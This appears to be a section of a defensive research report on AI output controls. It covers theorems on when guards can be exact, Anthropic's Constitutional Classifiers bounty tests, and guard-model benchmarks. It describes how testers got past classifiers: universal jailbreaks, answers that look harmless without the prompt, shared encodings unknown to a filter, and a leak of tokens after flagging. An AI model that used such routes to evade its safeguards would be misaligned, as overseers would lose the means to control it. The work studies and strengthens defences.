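The main argument for a single definition is that it would make comparison easier. If "output control" always meant the same thing, a hotel could compare two suppliers' products, an auditor could reuse a colleague's findings, and researchers could test competing tools on the same task. Participants at NIST's January 2026 workshop on AI and cybersecurity asked for consistent AI terminology, though not specifically for output controls. MITRE notes that components that moderate outputs go by different names, such as supervisors and guardrails. It also says that "diverse and dynamic terminology" makes weaknesses in AI systems harder to understand, but it does not propose one definition for everyone.

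MITRE's experience with CWE-1426 is also the best evidence for keeping several definitions. The entry covers failures to validate generated output against security, content and privacy policies, so it comes close to a shared definition. But MITRE now discourages analysts from using it to classify real vulnerabilities, citing possible major changes and "frequent misinterpretation". It asks them to look for the underlying cause and suggests narrower entries, including command injection (CWE-77), code injection (CWE-94) and improper encoding (CWE-116).

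The narrower entries are more useful for repairs. If a report on the hotel's page cites CWE-1426, the developer learns that something should have validated the output, but with CWE-116 the developer knows to fix the encoding. Broader entries are more useful to a customer comparing products, because a list of narrow technical faults may not show whether a product protects guests' privacy.

CWE-1426 is not a decisive test of the idea, however. A working group wrote the entry in June and July 2024 and chose to publish it quickly and add to it later. The definition might have caused less confusion if the group had spent more time on it.

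A more basic obstacle is that the frameworks have different purposes. A definition broad enough for all eight entries in the comparison would have to include checks on prompts, refusal training and tests of a model without its filters, so a supplier could claim an "output control" without checking any output. A definition limited to checks after generation would be clearer, but the EU Code would still need another term for the mitigations it accepts, and China's standard would need one for its test of the model itself.

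ATLAS takes a middle course, with one broad entry for guardrails that names eight types, including output moderation, groundedness checks and structured output validation. But all eight share the identifier AML.M0020, so readers can't tell from a reference to it which types a company has. Giving each type its own permanent identifier would solve much of this problem without forcing every framework to adopt the same requirements.

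Until then, companies can avoid the problem by describing the control itself. "We have guardrails" could refer to almost anything in the comparison table. The hotel could instead state that its own software masks any guest's phone number, except the signed-in guest's, before its page displays a reply. An auditor can test that claim with two guest accounts, whichever framework the hotel follows.

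## What mathematical proofs show about output controls

The hotel can test a narrow claim, such as that its software masks other guests' phone numbers. A supplier might make the broader promise that its filter stops every harmful reply and never blocks a good one. Mathematicians have identified cases in which nobody can keep such a promise, and others in which software can enforce a rule perfectly. Whether perfect enforcement is possible often depends on whether the rule is decidable.

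### Decidability

A yes-or-no question about texts is decidable if a single procedure, however slow, always finishes and gives the correct answer for any text. For example, "Does this reply contain the word 'refund'?" is decidable because a program can read the reply from beginning to end and report whether the word appears.

Some precise questions are undecidable. The best known is whether a computer program will eventually stop. Running the program answers the question if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers correctly for every program. If one did, a programmer could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction.

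This matters for output controls because language models write programs. Suppose an assistant writes a script that runs a long calculation and then deletes a folder. To determine whether the script will delete the folder, a filter has to determine whether the calculation will end. A filter that could do this for every script could also solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

### When an exact guard exists

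Amer and colleagues prove a general theorem about filters. In their model, a generator is a program that takes a prompt and some random choices and produces a text. A policy is the set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that examines the prompt and the output and always decides whether to block or pass the output. The guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output (no false negatives), permissive if it passes every permitted one (no false positives), and exact if it does both.

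The theorem shows that, for a generator that can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

Half of the proof is short. If the policy is decidable, some procedure always determines whether a text is forbidden, and the guard can run that procedure. For the other half, suppose that someone has an exact guard. The following steps then decide the policy:

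1. Take any text.
2. Try every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until the generator produces that text. The search always ends, because the generator can produce every text.
3. Give the guard the text and the prompt that produced it.
4. Read the guard's verdict, which is correct because the guard is exact.

These steps always end with a correct answer, so the policy must be decidable. If it isn't, there can be no exact guard.

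A guard for an undecidable policy also makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only 1,000, a developer could list them and reverse the verdict on each, which would produce an exact guard. The same argument works for any finite number. So a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that passes every permitted text must also pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

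The problem remains if the guard is a language model or makes random choices. Amer and colleagues show that every guard that makes random choices has some output on which it is wrong at least half the time. They also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no single auditing procedure can take every guard's code and correctly determine whether that guard is sound. An auditor may still be able to prove that a particular guard is sound.

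The theorem assumes that the generator can produce every text, which is a strong assumption because real models have a maximum output length. A length limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a table listing the right verdict for each one would in principle be an exact guard. But a table of every 100-character message in lowercase letters and spaces would need about 10¹⁴³ entries. For an undecidable policy, there is also no general method for constructing the right guard for each length limit. The theorem does not rule out that a particular chatbot has a simple exact guard that needs little compute.

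### Four checks from a banking standard

A bank can use the theorem to help decide which requirements to treat as absolute. FINOS's *Model Output Filtering and Sanitisation* requires checks for format, malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content. The theorem applies to a check only after the bank has specified which texts that check forbids, and each check has both easy and hard versions.

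| Check | A version that software can enforce exactly | A version that depends on meaning or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A payment record has every required field and correctly nested brackets | The record expresses what the customer wanted |
| Malicious patterns | The reply matches none of the patterns on a fixed list | The reply contains no program that would delete files when run |
| Sensitive data | The reply contains no account number from the bank's records except the customer's own | Nobody could work out another customer's identity from the reply |
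| Inappropriate content | The reply contains no phrase on a fixed list | The reply would not lead a reader to harm anyone |

Every version in the middle column is decidable. A program can search for a fixed list of phrases in a single pass through the text. Checking nested brackets takes a slightly more powerful program, but that program also always finishes with the right answer.

In the last column, only the version about programs is certain to be undecidable, provided that the model can write any program. Amer and colleagues prove this for every policy that judges programs only by their actions, unless it forbids all programs or none. The bank can avoid the problem by narrowing the rule, for example to forbid only programs that delete a file within their first 1,000 steps. This rule is decidable because software can run a program for 1,000 steps in an isolated environment and check whether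 it deletes a file.

The proof about harm to readers is much more limited because it covers only an idealized recipient that runs any program in a message, without mistakes and with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues state that it is "not a theorem about persuasion", so nobody has proved that a filter for dangerous advice to people must fail. The more immediate difficulty is that people disagree about which advice is dangerous, as the Qwen team found when it needed a "controversial" label.

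A rule about meaning can also be decidable. For example, a procedure can identify every false statement about whole numbers that uses only addition, though no procedure can do this for statements that use both addition and multiplication.

Enforcing a written rule perfectly doesn't guarantee that customers are safe. The bank could make "inappropriate content" decidable by defining it as whatever its guard model scores above 0.5. The guard would then enforce the policy exactly, but it would still pass any threat that the model scored at 0.3.

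### Stopping actions instead of judging text

An execution monitor can sometimes enforce a rule that no text filter can enforce exactly. Suppose the hotel forbids its assistant's scripts to delete booking records. A filter that reads a script in advance has to predict whether the script will ever issue the delete command, while a monitor can stop the command when it is about to run. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact, meaning that it prevents every action on the forbidden list and never stops a program that doesn't attempt one.

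They therefore favor controlling an agent's actions at the system boundary over judging in advance the text that requests them. For the hotel, this would mean a rule in the payment system that rejects any refund on a non-refundable booking, regardless of what the assistant wrote or whether anyone had manipulated it.

The guarantee depends on a complete list of forbidden actions and on a monitor that checks every action and can block it. If the assistant could also issue refunds through an older system that the monitor didn't cover, the guarantee would not hold. A monitor that can only block actions can't enforce a rule that every complaint eventually gets an answer.

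Sending a message is also an action. If a policy forbids the assistant from delivering harmful text, the monitor has to judge the text at the moment of delivery, and checking it then doesn't make an undecidable policy decidable. The same problem arises when a program performs only ordinary actions, such as writing a file, but what it writes is harmful.

According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider had already shown that the rules enforceable by analyzing a program's text are exactly the decidable ones. The paper also cites Ray's result that a gate checking an agent's tool calls can enforce a rule only if it can recognize at each point whether the actions so far are acceptable.

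### Vassilev's theorem about prompts

The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 concerns attacks through prompts. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) considers an organization that has a policy on which prompts to block and a "checker" to enforce it. A checker can be any kind of guardrail, including filters and monitoring. The first version of the theorem assumes that prompts can have any length, computing power is unlimited, and the policy forbids infinitely many prompts. It states that for any checker there is a truth about the forbidden prompts that the checker cannot verify, whatever proof it receives.

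Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. The argument uses the statement that no program of *n* bits or fewer can output a given forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs are that short, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

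Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of the forbidden prompts. A programmer could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof, and then outputs the corresponding prompt. The number *n* takes up very little space in this program, and the rest has a fixed length, so for a large enough *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. This is a contradiction, because no program that short can output that prompt.

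NIST summarizes the proof as showing that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". This goes further than the proof. The checker can't verify a truth about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without using that length. For example, a filter can perfectly enforce a ban on every prompt that contains a listed word, even though Vassilev's argument applies to that policy too.

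The stronger conclusion rests on the paper's separate argument that human language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to anticipate every way of expressing a harmful request. This argument is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem.

The second version of the theorem covers real models, which have a context window (the maximum amount of text they can process at once). Vassilev assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible prompts and concludes that the same limit applies. This version is less convincing because the search program has to contain the checker. In the first version, *n* can always be large enough to exceed the checker's length, but in a finite window, no prompt needs a program much longer than the prompt itself, which limits how large *n* can usefully be. A guard model with billions of parameters is far larger than the longest prompt, so the contradiction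 may never arise.

Vassilev notes that some systems check outputs instead of prompts and suggests that the same analysis covers them, but Vassilev's formal statements are about forbidden prompts. Amer and colleagues' theorem is about outputs, so it also covers a harmful answer to an innocent question. It also identifies policies that a guard can enforce perfectly.

NIST draws three recommendations from Vassilev's work. Organizations should constantly look for new adversarial prompts with "red teams", keep updating their guardrails against the prompts they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack take more resources than attackers have. To limit the damage, the hotel might cap the refunds its assistant can issue in a day. These recommendations are good advice for any filter that makes mistakes, whether or not a theorem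 shows that the mistakes are unavoidable.

### When the meaning depends on the reader

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied decidability theory directly to outputs in an earlier paper, *LLM Censorship*. They define censorship as a function that leaves permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with something permitted, such as an apology. They use Rice's theorem, a generalization of Turing's result, to show that no such function can reliably judge programs by their behavior. They acknowledge that this result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

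Their other main result holds even for outputs of limited length. Here, a text counts as forbidden if the reader could recover forbidden content from it. If the model and the reader can share a way of interpreting text that the filter doesn't know, any output might carry forbidden content, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing.

Amer and colleagues show that an exact guard exists whenever outputs have a maximum length. The two results appear to conflict because the papers define policies differently. Amer and colleagues fix the set of forbidden texts in advance, while Glukhov and colleagues let it depend on what each reader knows. A fixed set is realistic for a script tag, which has the same effect in a customer's browser whoever asked for it. For weapons instructions, the reader's knowledge matters more. Even then, Glukhov and colleagues' result requires a model that can follow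 the reader's instructions precisely, and it is more relevant to a determined attacker than to a hotel guest asking a routine question.

Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can combine several permitted answers to get something that a filter would have blocked in a single answer. They recommend treating censorship as a computer security problem, in which organizations control access and monitor users because no single barrier is perfect. An organization could also restrict a system to a list of approved answers, which offers a real guarantee but makes a language model much less useful. The hotel might accept that for questions about its cancellation policy, where a few dozen answers could be enough.

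### When a filter would take too long

A filter can also be possible in principle but too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that a sender can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have good candidates for them, but their security is an assumption.

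If time-lock puzzles exist, then for every harmless model there is another model, about equally fast, that produces harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the harmless model's outputs. A filter is efficient if its running time grows only moderately as the problem gets larger. The result holds even for efficient filters that use more computing time than the model.

The proof needs a measure of which outputs are harmful. This measure represents an output's real-world consequences, which neither the model nor the filter can look up, although both may have learned from examples. Ball and colleagues construct the second model and the measure together so that recognizing a harmful output would require solving a puzzle that takes far too long.

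The theorem therefore shows that such a model and such a kind of harm could exist, not that Llama Guard will miss a threat. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. They are more concerned with outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customers.

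Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about prompts, for filters that run much faster than the model. Many guard models meet that condition because developers keep them small to save time and money. The researchers concede that the model in this proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This precedent is a good reason to keep looking for such weaknesses in AI models, but it isn't evidence that current models have them.

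Ball and colleagues' theorems support only the claim that no efficient external filter works for every possible model. Their broader conclusion is that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that a system's judgment has to be part of its intelligence. The theorems do not show that refusal training, or a probe inside the model, would succeed where an external filter fails.

Some requests would be difficult even for a filter with perfect judgment. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models an AI that gives a defender public advice, which an attacker can also read. It proves that helping the defender under these conditions involves a fundamental tradeoff. Giving vetted customers private access, as Anthropic does with Mythos, departs from the assumption that the advice is public.

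### Requirements as tolerated error rates

None of these theorems sets a minimum average error rate. A guard can make mistakes on infinitely many texts and still have a low average error rate if those texts almost never occur.

Amer and colleagues prove that a guard can block every forbidden output while keeping the share of ordinary outputs it wrongly blocks as low as anyone chooses. Suppose 5,000 standard replies make up 99.9% of what the hotel's assistant writes. Staff could review all 5,000, let the acceptable ones through and block everything else. If the staff made no mistakes, this guard would block every forbidden reply and wrongly block at most 0.1% of all replies. The method is much less practical for a general chatbot, which rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.

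A low average is also weak evidence of safety against attackers, who look for the cases that a guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the expected loss from each use of a system, which is the probability that the user is an attacker, multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the smallest loss from a successful attack. If 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, 20% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $500,000, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, even if the guard almost never makes a mistake with ordinary users.

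Amer and colleagues therefore advise against requiring that a system "never" produce something defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend stating a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use in which it applies, and the kind of attacker the system has to withstand. The policy should also specify who reviews the mistakes. The hotel could replace "the assistant must never give dangerous advice" with three limits:

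- In ordinary conversations with guests, at most 1 reply in 10,000 gives advice that the hotel's reviewers consider dangerous.
- When professional testers attack the assistant for a week, at most 1 attempt in 100 produces such advice.
- The filter blocks at most 1 in 100 acceptable replies.

Existing frameworks contain parts of this, such as the numerical limits in China's GB/T 45654-2025 and the EU Code's requirement to withstand attackers. The FINOS control requires a bank to redact, encode or reject content that violates its policy. Taken literally, that allows no missed violations, which is reasonable for a list of account numbers but not for "inappropriate content". A bank can keep absolute requirements for rules that software can enforce exactly and set acceptable error rates for the rest.

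Amer and colleagues argue that even when a single mistake could be catastrophic, blocking more outputs has its own dangers, because a filter might withhold a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. They want organizations to count the harm from blocked answers as well as from delivered ones, but they don't claim that every restriction is dangerous. The third limit in the hotel's list is a start, but it treats a blocked restaurant tip and a blocked allergy warning as equally serious.

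The organization also has to be able to measure the error rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 reply in 10,000 is dangerous, the hotel would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen replies and find no dangerous ones. If it checked 1,000 and found none, it could rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

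## What controlled tests of output controls have found

The most detailed public measurements of an output control's error rates come from Anthropic. The company built its first Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then paid outsiders to try to get that help anyway. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses these classifiers as a minimum standard.

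### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of restricted topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training wrote questions on these topics, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers varied the wording, for example by translating it, and added harmless text from contractors. Including training examples from the permitted list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because those examples marked the boundary between restricted and permitted topics more precisely.

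The system had two classifiers, both adapted from language models. The input classifier checked the prompt. The output classifier read only the answer and, after each token, estimated how likely the finished answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

Anthropic gave 405 people access to a prototype, and 183 of them actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made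 it unusable as a product.

The exercise also exposed a fault outside the classifiers, which testing the output classifier alone would not have revealed. An implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

Anthropic then built a version that used less computing power, with a policy limited to chemical weapons, and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts. The company's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a statistically insignificant difference, and increased computing use by 23.7%. In 117 of the 10,000 attempts, the output classifier stopped the answer only after a user would have seen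 harmful content.

The average refusal rate does not show the large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a graduate-level one. A research chemist could find the system much more obstructive than the average customer would.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. Four participants then got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in one respect, because software told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out.

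### Judging the question and answer together

Attackers got past the output classifier with answers that looked harmless when read without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which first assesses the prompt and then reads it together with the answer as the model writes.

This took 50% more computation than the older pair, so the researchers added a first stage that uses little computation and selects which exchanges need the more demanding classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads Claude's internal computations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In the table, a high-risk bypass is one that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail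 of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk bypasses found | Computing cost relative to the first system | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 test queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

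The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no more robust than the first, testers would still have found, on average, only between three and four high-risk bypasses in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also less certain because the systems guarded different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

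The search for universal jailbreaks gives some further support. Participants found four in the first system, one in the second and none in the last two. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

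In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refuses 0.073% of traffic and the final one 0.05%, so changing the design reduced refusals by about a third. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original paper, but the sevenfold improvement this suggests is larger than the effect of the design change.

### What each layer contributes

Few experiments separate the effects of refusal training, input checks and output checks. Sharma and colleagues did so by adding one layer at a time and testing with a sample of the prompts that participants had written for the prototype.

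| Layers in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other two layers, but these were only 1.5% of the total. The researchers did not test it without the input classifier, and it might have stopped most of the same attacks if it had come first, so the result doesn't show that output checks matter less than input checks. An improved version of the prototype wrongly refused only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic and let even fewer of these attacks through, so the prototype's high refusal rate does not explain the result. But participants had not written their prompts to beat the improved version.

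Refusal training looks weak in the table partly because of how the researchers obtained the prompts. Participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get around the classifiers, so even a model without safeguards rarely gave a harmful answer. Refusal training let through 14% of these attacks. In the later test with machine-generated attacks, the researchers kept only prompts that worked on a model without safeguards, and 86% of them got past refusal training.

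One layer of protection can mask the effect of another. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (2026) used an input filter of nine simple text patterns, unlike the trained classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In an earlier round, the filter and a model together gave about the same results as the filter alone, so it was unclear what the model's own refusals added. The new experiment separates input filtering from refusal training by comparing two servers that differ only in whether they have the filter. It doesn't measure the effect of the output control, because both servers remove passwords and similar credentials from outputs.

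Layers help most when they fail on different cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and that the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. These measurements address the warning in NIST's attack taxonomy that a detector and a model may share weaknesses, but they cover only one kind of attack data.

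A classifier can also receive the answer but base its label mostly on the prompt. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, built a guard model for responses and tested it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The first version classified both answers correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. It had learned to rely on the prompt because 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, so it could usually predict the label before reading further. As an output check, it would have worked more like a second input check. Extra training on matched pairs of answers largely corrected the problem.

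### Guard models on model responses

Most deployers use a ready-made guard model, and researchers usually compare these models by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The table shows F1 scores that Lenin and colleagues measured or collected for guard models checking model responses. The average covers six English test sets, including SafeRLHF, XSTest-Response and WildGuardTest.

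| Guard model | English average | SafeRLHF | XSTest-Response | WildGuardTest | Test in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 70.5 | 45.2 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 68.9 | 42.5 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 53.4 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 65.6 | 52.6 | 83.0 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 81.4 | 64.2 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (4B) | 83.6 | 69.8 | 92.7 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
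| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B) | 83.6 | 81.7 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 83.1 (separate version) |

Size is a poor guide to quality here, since the smallest model ties for the best English average and the largest has the worst. The comparison is not independent, because Lenin and colleagues built HaloGuard and took the other scores from published reports, some by rival developers. They also studied HaloGuard's mistakes on the six English sets before generating its extra training data. They removed copies of the test items, but the model may still do better on these sets than it would on new ones.

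A useless guard can also get a high F1 score. In the version of SafeRLHF that Lenin and colleagues used, 55% of the responses are unsafe. A guard that flagged every response would have an F1 of 71 on that set, higher than any score they list for rival guards, although those scores may come from a different sample. In a real service, the same guard would block every response, even though nearly all of them are acceptable.

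Separate error rates are more informative than an average because they show a deployer whether to expect missed unsafe responses or wrongly flagged safe ones. At the same threshold, HaloGuard misses 30% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. In another dataset, Aegis 2.0, it misses 8% and wrongly flags 27%.

*Exstill* (2026), a report on a computer chip for language models, compares four public guards with two of its developers' own on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks. Running every guard on the same items makes the comparison fairer, though these developers too had a product to promote. The results show that guards with nearly equal F1 scores can differ greatly in how often they flag harmless items. The developers' larger guard came within 0.2 F1 points of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on English responses, but in one test of false alarms it flagged 9.8% of the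 items, less than half of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's rate.

Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard. They attributed 19% at least partly to wrong benchmark labels and 18% to differences in policy, and counted about two-thirds as real errors by the model. A lead of one or two points on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that one guard is better than another.

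### Other languages and unfamiliar material

WildGuardTest is the best English set to compare with the 17-language test because about one response in six is unsafe in both. WildGuard scores 75 on WildGuardTest but 64 on the 17-language test, and Llama Guard 4 drops from 66 to 53, while Qwen3Guard-Gen drops by only about one point. The size of the drop varies by guard, so a deployer can't infer a guard's performance in Hindi from its English score.

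Checks for false statements have a similar problem. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) trained detectors on English examples and tested them in other languages. In a test about capital cities, one method's ability to rank false answers above true ones fell by more than 19% in German and 34% in Urdu. Detectors trained on all the languages together scored within three points of detectors trained on the language being tested.

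Refusal training may carry over better to other languages, at least in large commercial models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested two models and found that their safety in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of the English level. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations and found that 22 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Neither study tested output filters, although the second has "guardrails" in its title. A company that relies on such results might assume that its filter works equally well in every language its model supports.

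Guard models also do worse on material unlike their training data. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a set of selected violations but 54% of the attacks in a benchmark for AI agents. It wrongly blocked 9–10% of permitted items in both. The model was trained to detect harmful content, but an agent can break its operator's rules with text that contains nothing offensive.

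*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guard models from seven organizations and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks. The drop may have occurred because the models had seen benchmark questions during training. The study tested prompts, not responses, so the drop may be larger or smaller for output checks.

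*Poly-Guard* (2025) found that false positive rates on a legal test set based on the California bar were 90% for Llama Guard 2, 60% for the larger Llama Guard 3, 11% for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and zero for Azure's filter. Zero is not necessarily a good result, because a filter that never flagged legal misconduct would score the same. A law firm would also need to know how many forbidden items each product caught.

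### When forbidden outputs are rare

Benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of forbidden outputs than most real services do. Suppose a service generates one million outputs, of which 100 are forbidden. A check that detects 99% of forbidden outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted ones will block 99 forbidden outputs and 9,999 permitted ones, so about 99% of the outputs it blocks are permitted.

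Catching more forbidden outputs would barely change this, because a check that caught all 100 would still block 9,999 permitted ones. The operator has to reduce false positives, either by raising the threshold for blocking or by sending flagged outputs to a second check. The table shows both options with invented figures and assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's.

| Arrangement | Forbidden outputs blocked | Forbidden outputs passed | Permitted outputs blocked | Share of blocked outputs that are permitted |
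|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 99% |
| Higher threshold (80% detection, 0.01% false positives) | 80 | 20 | 100 | 56% |
| Two checks in sequence, each with the original error rates | 98 | 2 | 100 | 51% |

The second check reduces false positives nearly as much while letting far fewer forbidden outputs through. This explains the appeal of Anthropic's staged design, in which the first stage can flag harmless exchanges without refusing them. In practice the two checks will make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit will be smaller.

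The right threshold also depends on the harm. Blocking 9,999 harmless answers to stop 99 bad ones may be reasonable if the 99 would help someone build a weapon, but not if they were only rude. The base rate can differ between customers of the same product, so a threshold that works for a public chatbot may not suit a research laboratory.

Tests of real tools show this effect. *HALLMARK* (2026) studies software that looks for invented citations, a common kind of false output. If 2% of citations are invented, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. Models that flag more citations catch at least 89% of the invented ones, but an even larger share of their flags are false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests models as monitors that predict harmful behavior. It assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, 800 times the rate in the example above. Even at that rate, no model it tested kept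 both missed cases and false alarms low enough for reliable use.

### How AISI advises developers to evaluate safeguards

AISI published its advice on testing safeguards against misuse in February 2025. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who can use the system and those that keep protections effective over time.
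3. Gather evidence, for example from attacks by testers, existing datasets and automated attacks.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will develop new attacks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The first step matters because a test result applies only to the policy, model and testers involved. Anthropic's low attack rates concern weapons, so they do not show how well the same method would catch hate speech or false refund promises. Its final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a new model would need new tests. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did. AISI recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess the developer's evidence.

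AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) addresses how to turn test results into a decision about release. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so a developer can test them separately and then estimate how much they would slow an attacker down together. The accompanying paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), uses this estimate in a risk model. The developer estimates how much harm people would cause without the AI system, given how long it would take them and how many would persist. Subtracting this from the estimated harm with the system and its safeguards in place gives the risk that the release adds.

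How much safeguards reduce an attacker's chance of success depends heavily on assumptions about the task. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, a person must complete every step of a process, with a 95% chance of success at each step if the AI has no safeguards. With safeguards, the chance per step is 77%, based on their best tester's results. For a 50-step process, they estimate that this reduces the overall chance of success by about five orders of magnitude. For a five-step process, the same figures give a much smaller reduction in the overall chance, from 77% to 27%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and people can recover from mistakes, so they present the model only as an illustration.

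In AISI's example, the developer keeps estimating the risk after release, for instance through an ongoing bounty program. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes the service. A one-time test before launch would not meet this standard.

Developers still have no agreed way to compare their results, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It recommends shared benchmarks, with false positive rates on harmless prompts and separate results for each kind of biological risk. It also recommends that developers report on every major version of a service instead of once per model. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a good result for one could be badly wrong for the other.

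## What incident records and deployed systems show

OWASP drew on incident records for the first time when it ranked the risks in its 2026 list for language model applications. These records show what went wrong in real use, whereas controlled tests measure how output controls perform on prompts that researchers chose.

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Classifiers then identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort by type of risk. OWASP's press release mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents", but Invicti and Respan give both figures in their summaries of the full document.

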